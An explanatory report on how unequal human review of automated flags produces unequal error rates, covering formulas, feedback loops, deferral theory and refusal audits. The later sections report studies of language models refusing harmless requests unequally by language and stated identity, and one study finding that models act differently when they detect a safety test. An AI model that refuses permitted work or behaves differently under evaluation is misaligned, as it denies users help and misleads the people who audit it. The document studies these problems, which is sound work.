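# Unequal Human Review as a Hidden Source of Unequal Treatment by AI Systems

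## What unequal review is and the terms needed to study it

Unequal human review occurs when an organisation holds everyone to the same written rules but has human reviewers check some users' cases more often or more carefully than others'. It can arise wherever an automated system makes the first judgement and there are too few reviewers to check every judgement, including on social media platforms, in AI chatbots, in lending and hiring, and in tax offices.

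Suppose an actor and a schoolteacher each post the same photograph of a mastectomy scar on a platform that bans nudity but makes an exception for medical images. The platform's classifier, a program that flags likely violations, marks both photographs as probable nudity. The actor's post stays up while an employee reviews it, recognises the scar and applies the medical exception. The platform removes the teacher's post within seconds, and nobody reviews it. The same rule and classifier applied to both posts, but only the actor's received human review. The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Two users ask the same question about a toxic chemical and an automated filter blocks both, but a person checks the block on only one of the accounts.

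### The parts of a review system

A *specification* is the set of written rules for how an AI system or a platform should treat a request, post or case. On a social platform, this is the content policy. At an AI company, it may be a document like OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions take precedence. Behaviour can fall short of a specification for everybody at once, and OpenAI conceded in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text. Unequal review instead creates a gap between specification and behaviour that varies with who is asking. Some of this gap may also be hard to test from outside, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the document includes commitments on training intent and deployment, not just directly measurable behaviour.

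A *flag* is a first judgement, usually automated, that a case may break the specification. In a *false positive*, the system treats a case that follows the rules as a violation, as with the teacher's photograph. In a *false negative*, it lets through a case that breaks them.

Several different rates sound alike and are easy to confuse. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, use the standard definition of the false positive rate, which here means the share of rule-following cases that the system treats as violations. If a platform receives 10,000 posts that follow its rules and flags 100 of them, its false positive rate is 1%. Suppose it also flags 50 posts that break the rules. A reviewer who checks all 150 flags and never errs will reverse 100 of them. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed flags that the reviewer reverses, so for this same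 classifier it is 67%.

A company can calculate the overturn rate from its review queue. The false positive rate is harder to measure because it requires the true answer for posts that no one examined. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where people learn the truth only about the cases they chose to look at. The problem is especially awkward here because we know least about how the system treats the people who get the least review.

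A *tier* is a class of users, customers or queries that gets its own level of review or its own safeguards. *Oversight intensity* is how much human review a tier gets. Its components, which can change independently, are the share of cases reviewed, the reviewers' skill and powers, and the time they take. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) simulated a system in which AI agents audit decisions about scarce resources. When the load rose, the share of decisions the auditor reached fell sharply, but its judgement on those decisions barely changed. Reviewing the riskiest cases first, instead of in order of arrival, raised coverage from 65.6% to 91.7% with no extra capacity. An agent that audited its own work objected to well under 1% of its decisions, while a separate auditor objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy at issue. The auditors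 were language models, and human reviewers working through a backlog may well become less careful as well as slower. Even so, the number of reviewers is not enough to tell whether a tier is getting fewer reviews or worse ones.

The *routing rule* is the rule, list or classifier that decides which cases go to which level of review. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes that platforms commonly use algorithms to order their moderators' queues, for example by putting first the posts most likely to do serious harm or to reach the most people. The choice of rule can greatly change how many harmed people reviewers find with the same effort. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewers who looked at the 5% of automated hiring decisions with the highest bias scores would find 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed. Choosing the 5% by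 the candidates' group membership would find 6%, no better than choosing at random.

*Deferral* is when an automated system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Escalation* is when a case moves to a more senior reviewer, a specialist team, another model or an outside authority. Canetti and colleagues show that a designer can equalise error rates between groups among the cases the machine decides itself. They warn that this doesn't guarantee equal error rates across the whole process, because the people or systems that decide the deferred cases also make mistakes. A fair comparison between groups therefore has to use final outcomes, including those of deferred cases.

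### Three purposes of review

Whether a person should want more review depends on what the reviewer is looking for.

*Protective review* is a second look at a flagged case before any penalty, meant to catch wrongful flags. It usually helps the person reviewed, because the penalty would go ahead without it and the reviewer can cancel a punishment but has little power to add one. The disadvantages fall on other people. If a flagged post does break the rules, anyone it hurts continues to be hurt until a reviewer decides, and flagged users further down the queue get less of the reviewers' time.

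There is a reasonable case for giving some people more human review. Brito Cruz, Lana and Jost (2023), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, use the term "layered moderation" for systems that treat users or content differently, for instance by adding a stage of human analysis. They argue that journalists and human rights defenders deserve this extra review because opponents target their accounts to silence them. On this view, whether unequal review is acceptable depends on the reason for it. They compare it to boarding an aircraft: nobody objects when the elderly and parents with babies go first, but the priority line looks less fair if it mostly serves premium customers.

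Review also helps only if the second look is better than the first, so one can say little more than that it usually helps. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical lender whose model hands its uncertain cases to a loan officer, who decides without seeing the model's prediction. Applicants from groups with patchy credit records would go to the officer more often, wait longer, and depend more on which officer they got. The example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect. The paper also cites empirical work on real lenders, in which most human overrides of the model were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

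*Investigative review*, such as a tax audit, is a search for violations among cases that nobody has yet judged. More of it puts the person reviewed at greater risk. If two groups break a rule equally often and inspectors search one of them twice as often, that group will receive roughly twice as many penalties, and its innocent members will spend more time producing documents. The people whom the violations would have harmed benefit, as do rule-breakers in the group that inspectors search less.

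*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection staff who decide which families to investigate, found that when staff worked without an algorithm, the share of cases they sent for investigation was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Black families therefore faced investigation far more often, but the figure doesn't show whether the additional investigations were warranted, since the underlying risks might differ. Staff with the algorithm's help produced more equal results than staff alone, and more equal results than the researchers estimated for the algorithm alone.

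*Quality review* is people reading cases to grade and improve a system, without aiming to penalize anyone. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a typical process in which human reviewers read a subset of consumer chats, judge whether the answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Users whose chats are reviewed lose some privacy, since Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. But Google is best placed to fix the failures that reviewers see, so users whose chats no one reads may keep their privacy and continue to have problems that go unfixed. The notice also allows Google to review chats to deal with violations of its terms, so one product can have more than one kind of review.

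One argument for uneven quality review is efficiency. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compared an even spread of human checks with a method that learns where checks are most valuable and sends them there. The targeted method reached the same accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in synthetic data, and up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. The survey figure is more realistic, and it is small. If savings in other settings are similar, an organisation that preferred to treat everyone alike would need only slightly more human labels to do so.

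The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, quoted by the Python Software Foundation (2017), says that "The privileged are processed more by people, the masses by machines." This describes protective review well but investigative review badly, since a taxpayer, for example, is better off when a machine accepts their return without human scrutiny. We therefore cannot judge how well a group is doing from the amount of human attention it receives unless we know what the attention is for.

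### How people end up in a tier

Organisations sort people into tiers in at least five ways, and often use several at once.

- By a list of names. Staff pick out particular accounts for different handling, as Meta did with the politicians, media organisations and business partners on the lists examined in the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. (The Board is the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.)
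- By payment or contract. Google (2026) promises business, education and public-sector customers of its Workspace products that no one outside their own organisation will review their content without permission, and some AI companies offer zero data retention (ZDR), under which the company does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them.
- By verified identity. A *verified access* programme gives users who pass an identity check a model with fewer restrictions.
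- By a risk score. A model estimates how dangerous, how uncertain or how prominent a case is, and people look at the cases above some threshold.
- By language or country. This is often a by-product of hiring. The Oversight Board reports that for some languages Meta relied on reviewers who were not native speakers and who worked with translation tools.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that the risk score can divide people along social lines, even though it looks like the most neutral of these because it applies one threshold to everyone. Models' predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are scarce in the training data, so the same threshold sends more people from those groups to human review, creating what they call a "two-track decision process". In their reading of British equality law, being placed on the slower and less consistent human track can count as a disadvantage in itself,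 which the organisation would then have to justify.

But a difference in review rates can be a correction for bias rather than a sign of unfairness. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trained a model to decide when to defer to a human decision-maker who might be biased. The model learned to offset that bias by deferring at different rates for two groups. Forcing the rates to be equal would have removed the correction.

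### Why the difference stays hidden

The specification is the same for all users, so reading it does not show whether some of its exceptions are out of reach for most people's cases. Meta repeatedly told the public that the same policies applied to everybody. The Oversight Board called such statements misleading because only a small subset of posts reached a reviewer with the power to apply all of the policies.

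People also rarely learn which tier they are in. Meta did not tell users when they were on its lists. In the example above, the teacher would receive a removal notice but would not learn about the actor's identical photograph. Even a teacher who suspected unequal treatment would have trouble proving it, because both tiers usually get the same outcome when the classifier is right. The gap shows up as a difference in rates across many cases, and a single user sees only a handful.

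Reviewers inside the system are not much better placed than outsiders to notice unequal review, because they don't see the cases that the routing rule sent elsewhere. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a division of labour that helps explain this. Real-time oversight deals with individual cases, systemic oversight watches for patterns across groups, and compliance oversight judges whether a reported problem really is a fairness problem. Finding a gap between tiers is a job for systemic oversight, and it requires someone to record each case's tier and compare the results. Otherwise the records may look reassuring, because cases that no one reviews produce no reversals. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* makes the similar point that a system can appear from outside to be working when overloaded auditors miss cases.

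### What the evidence has to settle

Unequal review could be very common and still do little harm. Researchers should first find out whether error rates differ by tier once every review is finished. They might not differ if the classifier rarely errs or if reviewers approve whatever it flagged.

If error rates differ between tiers, it matters who is in each tier. A gap that follows race, income or language is more serious than one between two randomly chosen halves of the public, which would be arbitrary and annoying. Such a gap can arise without anyone choosing people on those grounds.

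Unequal review may also change how people behave. People who expect a lenient second look might take more risks than people who expect none, and those who expect an investigation might avoid things they are entitled to do. Reviewers and companies have their own incentives and may adapt as well. Error rates measured before these changes could then overstate or understate the later rates.

The last question is whether the specification still holds. One view is that it does, because there is still a single rule, and organisations enforce every rule with varying accuracy. Another is that it doesn't, because readers can no longer use it to predict how the system will treat them unless they also know their tier. Which view is better depends a good deal on how large the differences are and whether anyone intended them.

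## How unequal review changes error rates

A little arithmetic is enough to show that unequal review produces unequal error rates even when the classifier treats everyone identically. Take a platform with two kinds of account. Reviewers check every flag on a *listed* account before the platform removes anything. On *ordinary* accounts they check one flag in ten, and the platform removes the other flagged posts automatically. Five quantities describe what happens to each group:

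- f is the wrongful-flag rate, the share of rule-following posts that the classifier flags.
- t is the share of violations that the classifier flags.
- r is the share of flags that a reviewer checks.
- c is the share of wrongful flags that the reviewer clears, out of those checked.
- m is the share of correct flags that the reviewer clears by mistake, again out of those checked.

A rule-following post comes down only if the classifier flags it and nobody clears it. The chance that a reviewer both sees a wrongful flag and clears it is r·c, so

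false positive rate = f(1 − r·c).

A violation stays up if the classifier misses it, which has probability 1 − t, or if the classifier catches it and a reviewer wrongly lets it go, which has probability t·r·m. Adding these gives

false negative rate = (1 − t) + t·r·m.

The false positive and false negative rates are both counted after any review. More review lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so a difference in the amount of review, r, is enough on its own to make both rates differ between groups.

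### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose each group publishes 100,000 posts, of which 5% break the rules. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of rule-following posts and catches 90% of violations, so it flags 6,400 posts from each group, 1,900 wrongly and 4,500 correctly. Reviewers clear 80% of the wrongful flags they see and mistakenly clear 10% of the correct ones.

| | Listed accounts: every flag reviewed | Ordinary accounts: a tenth reviewed | Each group, if reviews were shared equally |
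|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 6,400 | 640 | 3,520 |
| Rule-following posts removed | 380 | 1,748 | 1,064 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Share of violations left up | 19% | 10.9% | about 15% |
| Overturn rate | about 31% | about 31% | about 31% |

A rule-following post from an ordinary account is 4.6 times as likely to be removed as one from a listed account. More violations from listed accounts also stay online, because reviewers sometimes clear flags that were correct. The harm this does depends on who sees the posts. If listed accounts have large audiences, the 950 violations they keep online could do more harm than the 545 on ordinary accounts.

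Reviewing all of a group's flags instead of a tenth of them restores 1,368 more rule-following posts and 405 more violations, or about 3.4 rule-following posts for each violation. That ratio depends heavily on the classifier. If its false-positive rate, f, fell below about 0.6%, equally skilled reviewers would restore more violations than rule-following posts, because there would be so few wrongful flags to correct.

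The gap does not show up in the overturn rate. Reviewers reverse 1,970 of 6,400 flags on listed accounts and 197 of 640 on ordinary ones, which is 31% in both cases. Reviewing fewer flags reduces reversals and reviews in the same proportion, so r cancels out. Raw counts are misleading because the platform's records contain ten times as many confirmed mistakes against listed accounts as against ordinary ones. Someone who read only those records might conclude that the classifier was biased against listed accounts.

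Complaints have a similar weakness. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which derives bounds on moderation quality from records platforms already hold, cites Schwemer's observation that complaint counts understate error because not everyone with a good case appeals. Schwemer proposes working with an estimate of the unappealed share. If ordinary users appeal less often than listed ones, a single platform-wide estimate would still hide that difference.

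Splitting the reviews equally between the groups would change who bears the errors, but not the total number of errors. The platform's 7,040 reviews are enough to check 55% of each group's flags. Each group would then lose 1,064 rule-following posts, for a total of 2,128, which is the same total as under the unequal split (380 + 1,748). The totals match because each review saves about 0.24 rule-following posts on average, whichever group's flags it checks. The total number of violations that stay up is also the same under both splits, at 1,495.

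On these numbers, the unequal split produces the same number of mistakes overall as an equal split would. A company and its critics would therefore have to argue about whether listed accounts deserve the protection, for example because a wrongful removal does more damage when many people read the account.

### When the groups or the reviewers differ

That result holds only if the groups have the same f, t and violation rate. Reviewers must also be equally accurate on both groups' posts, stay that accurate however many cases they get, and pick flags at random within each group. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the failures don't all change the result in the same direction.

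Suppose the classifier handles ordinary users' writing poorly, so that f is 4% for them and 2% for listed accounts. Reviewing an ordinary account's flag is then more likely to uncover a mistake. If reviewers still check all 6,400 listed flags and 640 ordinary ones, the two groups lose a total of 3,946 rule-following posts. Spending all 7,040 reviews on ordinary accounts would cut that total to about 3,122. Equal review rates would not give equal error rates either. Even if listed accounts got no review, reviewers would have to check 62.5% of ordinary flags to make the two false positive rates equal. This problem is at least detectable, because the overturn rate for ordinary accounts rises to 42%.

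A difference in c is harder to spot. Suppose f is again 2% for everyone and reviewers check every flag, but they clear only 40% of wrongful flags on ordinary accounts, perhaps because they don't know the language well. Ordinary users lose 1,140 rule-following posts and listed users lose 380, although both groups get the same amount of review. The overturn rate for ordinary accounts is now lower, at 19%. A manager could easily take this as a sign that the classifier wrongly flags fewer posts, and a classifier with an f of about 0.7% and skilled reviewers would produce the same figure.

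If c is close to zero, unequal review hardly matters, because the false positive rate is about f whatever the value of r. This can happen in practice. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The extra review had no appreciable effect on how many cases came back on appeal.

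Reviewers also differ from one another. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) represents each decision-maker as a pair of thresholds, one per group, so a judge who is harsher on one group needs less evidence before jailing its members. A computer can then work out which judge should get which case. In tests on synthetic data and real bail decisions, good matching beat random assignment on both accuracy and fairness, and it could keep outcomes fair even when half the judges were biased against one group. It worked better with a mixed pool of harsh and lenient judges. The paper makes the simplifying assumption that all judges estimate risk equally well and differ only in how much of it they tolerate. Still, the result means that two tiers with the same r can have quite different error rates depending on who staffs them, and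 that an organisation can reduce the gap without hiring anyone.

Random selection within a group is probably the least realistic assumption, since platforms usually rank their queues. Suppose a ranking puts doubtful flags first, so that 60% of the 640 ordinary flags that reviewers reach are wrongful, instead of 30%. Reviewers would then correctly restore 307 posts instead of 152, and the overturn rate would be 52%. Because early reviews in a ranked queue correct more errors than late ones, moving some reviewers from the end of the listed queue to the start of the ordinary queue would reduce total wrongful removals. The unequal split would therefore waste reviewers' effort as well as shift the burden of wrongful removals.

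Staffing often determines how many flags reviewers can reach. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that about half of hateful tweets fell within the 3.2% of content that classifiers scored highest. The classifiers were therefore useful for deciding what to review first, but moderating with them alone would have meant removing a lot of harmless speech or missing a lot of hate. In a simulation of classifiers and people working together, platforms' reported review staff were too few to reduce exposure to hate substantially, and results varied widely by language. The simulation deliberately assumed a more labour-intensive process than platforms probably use, so it may overstate the shortage.

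### Investigative review and selective labels

More investigative review has the opposite effect, producing more wrongful penalties and fewer missed violations. If examiners check a share r of people, detect a share d of the violators they examine, and wrongly penalise a share e of the innocent people they examine, the false positive rate is r·e and the false negative rate is 1 − r·d.

A hypothetical tax office covers a northern and a southern district, each with 100,000 taxpayers, 5% of whom break the rules. The office examines 30% of northerners and 10% of southerners, and its examiners detect 90% of the violations in the returns they open. They therefore find 1,350 violations in the north and 450 in the south, while 3,650 northern violators and 4,550 southern ones go undetected. If examiners also wrongly penalise 1% of the innocent people they examine, they will penalise 285 innocent northerners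 and 95 innocent southerners.

Anyone who looks only at recorded violations will think that northerners cheat three times as much. This is the selective labels problem again, a term that *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues. The paper gives the example of payment fraud, where a company can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. Likewise, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

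The tax office could avoid the mistake by dividing the number of violations it found by the number of returns it examined. In each district, examiners found violations in 4.5% of the returns they opened, which correctly suggests that the districts are alike. This method works only if the office picked returns at random. If it picked the most suspicious returns, and was better at identifying likely violations in one district than in the other, the rates would differ even if cheating were equally common in both.

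Measures of fairness can go wrong in the same way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker who sees true outcomes only for the people it accepts. An automated policy meant to make groups equally qualified can learn to accept people whose outcomes look similar across groups, even if the groups as a whole are not equally qualified. The paper proposes training a model to predict the missing outcomes and measuring fairness on the completed data. This is better than ignoring the rejected people, but the measurement then depends on how accurate the predictions about them are.

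### Feedback loops

Selective labels do more damage when an organisation uses its records to decide whom to examine next. Suppose the tax office divides next year's 40,000 examinations in proportion to this year's recorded violations. The north has 75% of the recorded violations, so it gets 30,000 examinations and the south gets 10,000, as before. The office will never find out that the districts are identical, and each year's records will seem to confirm that it was right to concentrate on the north.

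A small real difference in rule-breaking widens the gap in examinations. If 5.5% of northerners and 5% of southerners broke the rules, the ratio of examinations would grow by a tenth every year, from 3:1 to nearly 8:1 after ten years.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a general version of this. They represent police records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day they draw a ball at random and send an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the two crime rates are equal, each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. When the rate is 10% in the first neighbourhood and 11% in the second, the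 police end up sending every patrol to the second.

They also ran the urn with figures based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the busier of two neighbourhoods, but the urn settled on 100%. It helped to add crimes that residents had reported, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, but the urn still settled on the wrong share.

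If police visit one neighbourhood 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the remedy is to leave 90% of the crimes they discover in the first, and 10% of those in the second, out of the data. Over time this cancels the effect of looking harder in one place, as dividing by the number of examinations did for the tax office. With this correction, the urn moved to roughly the right shares, and so did a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, although its predictions remained noisy.

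The proof and the correction both assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail otherwise. It can't help if officers are quicker to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in another.

The same problem exists in protective review, where a platform may stop checking a kind of case because the few it did check turned out well. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform that uses reviewers' decisions to improve its classifier. The platform learns nothing new from posts that the algorithm does not send to reviewers, and it learns from the others late when the queue is long.

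*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can send a language model's doubtful answers to a human expert. The system measures the model's confidence, for example by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. It must estimate how often answers at each confidence level are correct, but it gets evidence only when an expert checks one. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, a naive system stops sending such answers to the expert and so never gets the evidence that many of them are wrong. The paper's solution is to use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until there is enough evidence for a higher one, so the system keeps requesting checks at the confidence levels where it has the least evidence.

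Saketos and colleagues show that this adds little loss in the long run. Compared with a policy set with all the accuracies known in advance, the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries when the right choice at each confidence level is clear-cut, and at worst roughly with the square root of that number. Their model has no user groups, but if some group's questions tended to fall at a particular confidence level, an early run of good luck could leave that whole group without review.

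### The theory of deferral

So far r has been a number that the organisation sets for each group. In many AI systems an algorithm decides case by case, and computer scientists have built a body of theory on how it should do so. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give a clean statement of the problem. A *classifier* makes predictions, and a *rejector* decides for each case whether the classifier's prediction stands or a human decides instead. The human may know things that the classifier doesn't. The aim is to choose both parts together so as to minimise

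P(the rejector keeps the case and the classifier is wrong) + P(the rejector defers the case and the human is wrong).

An organisation can limit the share of cases that go to a human reviewer and require the total error rate, including the reviewer's mistakes, to be the same for every group. Groups with the same total error rate can still face different kinds of error. One group might have mostly wrongful removals and another mostly missed violations.

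Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when some pair of linear rules makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip. This holds unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different are the same. In practice, they solve moderately sized cases exactly and use an approximation for larger ones.

The human's error rate is the important term in that formula. Older work on "rejection learning" applied a fixed penalty for each case the system referred to a human, as if all referrals were equally useful. *Predict Responsibly* replaced the fixed penalty with the human's expected error, and proved that the two methods coincide when the human is equally reliable on every case. Otherwise they can disagree sharply. If a model has low confidence on a rare type of melanoma but the doctor is even worse at recognising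 it, the model should still decide the case.

The paper tested this with simulated decision-makers, using data on criminal defendants and on patients. In one test, the simulated human had extra information but made random mistakes about younger defendants or male patients. The system learned to send the human fewer of those cases (lowering r where c was low) and more of the cases the human handled well. In this test, the systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup. However, the simulated humans were neural networks with artificial flaws, and real reviewers' weaknesses may be harder to learn.

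A system that defers whenever its confidence is low, without accounting for the human reviewer, can widen accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models decline to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold, and measured accuracy on the remaining answers. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a language task, declining half the questions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

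This happened because the models made confident mistakes about these groups. In one of the datasets, models had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat that condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and may confidently clear a patient who has the condition but no tube yet. That patient is untreated and most needs a human's attention, but a rule that sends cases to a human only when the model's confidence is low won't send this one. Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group had this problem much less, but this training requires knowing who belongs to which group.

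These figures leave out the cases the models declined. If skilled people handled those cases, and the worst-served group had more of them, the gap in final outcomes could be smaller than the gap Jones and colleagues measured. But human review cannot correct high-confidence mistakes that never reach a reviewer.

Canetti and colleagues developed a method that equalises error rates only among the cases a system does not defer. They tested it on 5,278 defendants in Florida, using scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. To equalise all four of their accuracy measures between Black and white defendants, the system had to defer between about 25% and 36% of all decisions, depending on which group it deferred. When it deferred only white defendants, it had to defer about two thirds of them. Many of the deferred people had very high or very low scores, so the system was deferring cases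 in which its prediction was fairly certain.

Being deferred can itself be harmful. Canetti and colleagues mention defendants who wait in jail for another hearing, patients who undergo invasive tests, and poor applicants for whom a delay is a serious problem even if they eventually get the loan. Two groups could therefore have identical error rates and still fare differently because one spends more time waiting. The error formulas at the start of this section don't include this harm.

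Deferral also makes error rates harder to define. Suppose a system wrongly marks half of a group's innocent members as risky. If it correctly clears the other half, its false positive rate is 50%. If it defers the other half instead, its false positive rate is 100% when we count only the cases it decided. Counting everyone brings the rate back to 50% but treats every deferral as a correct decision. A company could make the same system look good or bad by choosing between these definitions.

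### Recent work on who gets deferred

Neutral deferral rules treat groups unevenly partly because confidence scores can be accurate for the whole population but wrong for a particular group. Sargeant and colleagues point out that some of the difference in review rates is then a modelling fault, which the organisation could correct by recalibrating the scores or setting a separate threshold for each group. They also discuss showing the human the uncertain prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. This avoids a separate track for uncertain cases, but whether it leads to better decisions is an open question.

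When a type of case is rare in the training data, an AI system can defer it to a human much more often. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up only 3.21% of the training data. The methods were set to defer about 10% of cases overall, but they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. In a set of tweets, making one class rarer in training raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about nine tenths. These classes are types of case, such as a diagnosis, rather than groups of people, but if a type that is rare in the training data is more common in one community, that community will get more human review.

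Pesenti and colleagues also found, in an experiment with 226 people, that reviewers were less accurate on whichever class filled most of their queue. If this holds for moderators, c and m depend on the routing rule, so the formulas above need separate values for each rule. A group that is reviewed often because it is unfamiliar to the system might also be reviewed less accurately.

Queues can lead to unequal treatment of identical cases. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the best policy sends an answer to the expert only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from making the queue longer. This threshold rises with the backlog, so an answer that would go to an expert when the queue is short goes straight to the user when it is full. This is fairly harmless if busy periods affect everyone alike, but users in one time zone could regularly get less review than users in another.

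Much of the theory still leaves out fairness. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a deferral method with no explicit fairness constraints, and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system, for example, could reveal applicants' demographic characteristics. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that the standard fairness benchmarks ignore deferral and limits on clinicians' workload. A hospital could therefore choose a model that scores well on such a benchmark without knowing how its patients will fare when some of them have to wait for a doctor.

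## Controlled experiments on flags and on human reviewers

The formulas in the last section depend on how often a classifier wrongly flags each group's cases (f), how often reviewers clear those wrongful flags (c), and how often they clear correct flags by mistake (m). An outsider can estimate f by sending a system versions of the same request that differ in one thing, such as the dialect, the language or what the user says about themselves. Estimating c and m requires experiments with people, which cost more and are rarer. For chatbots, f often matters most, because usually nobody checks a wrongful refusal before it reaches the user.

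### Language and dialect

A system may rarely flag a group's posts because it serves that group badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested moderation tools on implicit hate and on harmless look-alikes, such as replies that condemn hate or posts in which people reclaim an insult. A word list flagged 52.7% of the look-alikes in English and only 4.3% in Arabic, but it covered so little Arabic that it also missed every example of implicit hate in that language. A longer English list wrongly flagged 70.2% of the look-alikes and still missed 45.7% of the implicit hate. Ordinary posts would probably produce far fewer wrongful flags, since the researchers picked look-alikes that are easy to confuse with hate.

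The same study tested three guard models, which are language models that screen requests to chatbots. They did better than the word list, but even the best result, in English, fell 12 points short of human annotators. The models weren't built to moderate hate speech, so these results may understate how well a purpose-built model would do.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request came after a short note, whose wording varied. In the Indian languages, the models refused 6.9% of harmless requests when the note was plain and 11.3% when it announced a scored safety test. The same change raised refusals of harmless English requests by only 1.1 percentage points.

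The test note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English, which closed the gap between them. If models recognise a safety test, the tester may therefore conclude that Hindi and Tamil speakers get the same protection as English speakers, when in ordinary use they get slightly less. All audits of this kind have this problem, because a model may treat the auditor differently from real users. The refusal counts are also imperfect. A language model produced them, and a native Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 of the 320 Telugu labels they checked.

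Differences between languages don't always favour the larger ones. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive words, a legitimate task. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and sentence length did not explain the difference.

Earlier research on dialect mostly concerned classifiers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises studies in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged African American English, even when the text did not mention race. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar pattern in emotion classifiers. One classifier had a false positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. The best classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and joy less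 often. However, emotion classifiers are not designed to detect rule-breaking. The two sets of texts also differed in content, so the dialect may not account for the whole gap.

Haq and Saldías's own experiment found almost the opposite for a chatbot. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, he didn't state an identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. When the instruction was in African American English, the difference was only 0.6 points.

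Haq and Saldías think that Gemma's safety training makes it respond to identity words but not to dialect. They may be right, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals they counted were outright, and users who said they were white received the most of these (15). In nearly all the rest, Gemma did something like asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly reasonable reply to half a sentence. Stating any identity also seems to have mattered considerably. Gemma gave 95 of these softer refusals to users who wrote standard English and stated no identity, 630 to users who said they were Black, and 848 to the other two stated identities combined. Each dialect appeared in only one wording of the instruction, so that wording, rather than the dialect, could explain the result.

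### Stated identity

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked models questions from national election surveys, each time after a short biography of the user. They built 2,700 biographies by varying ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of the models almost never refused to answer. Five refused at least 1% of the time:

| Model | Refusals, all users | Conservative users | Liberal users |
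|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | gap of 5 points or less | gap of 5 points or less |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | gap of 5 points or less | gap of 5 points or less |

The racial group refused most often varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43%), while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout refused white users most often (22.0% and 11.9%). An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to which group another model puts at a disadvantage.

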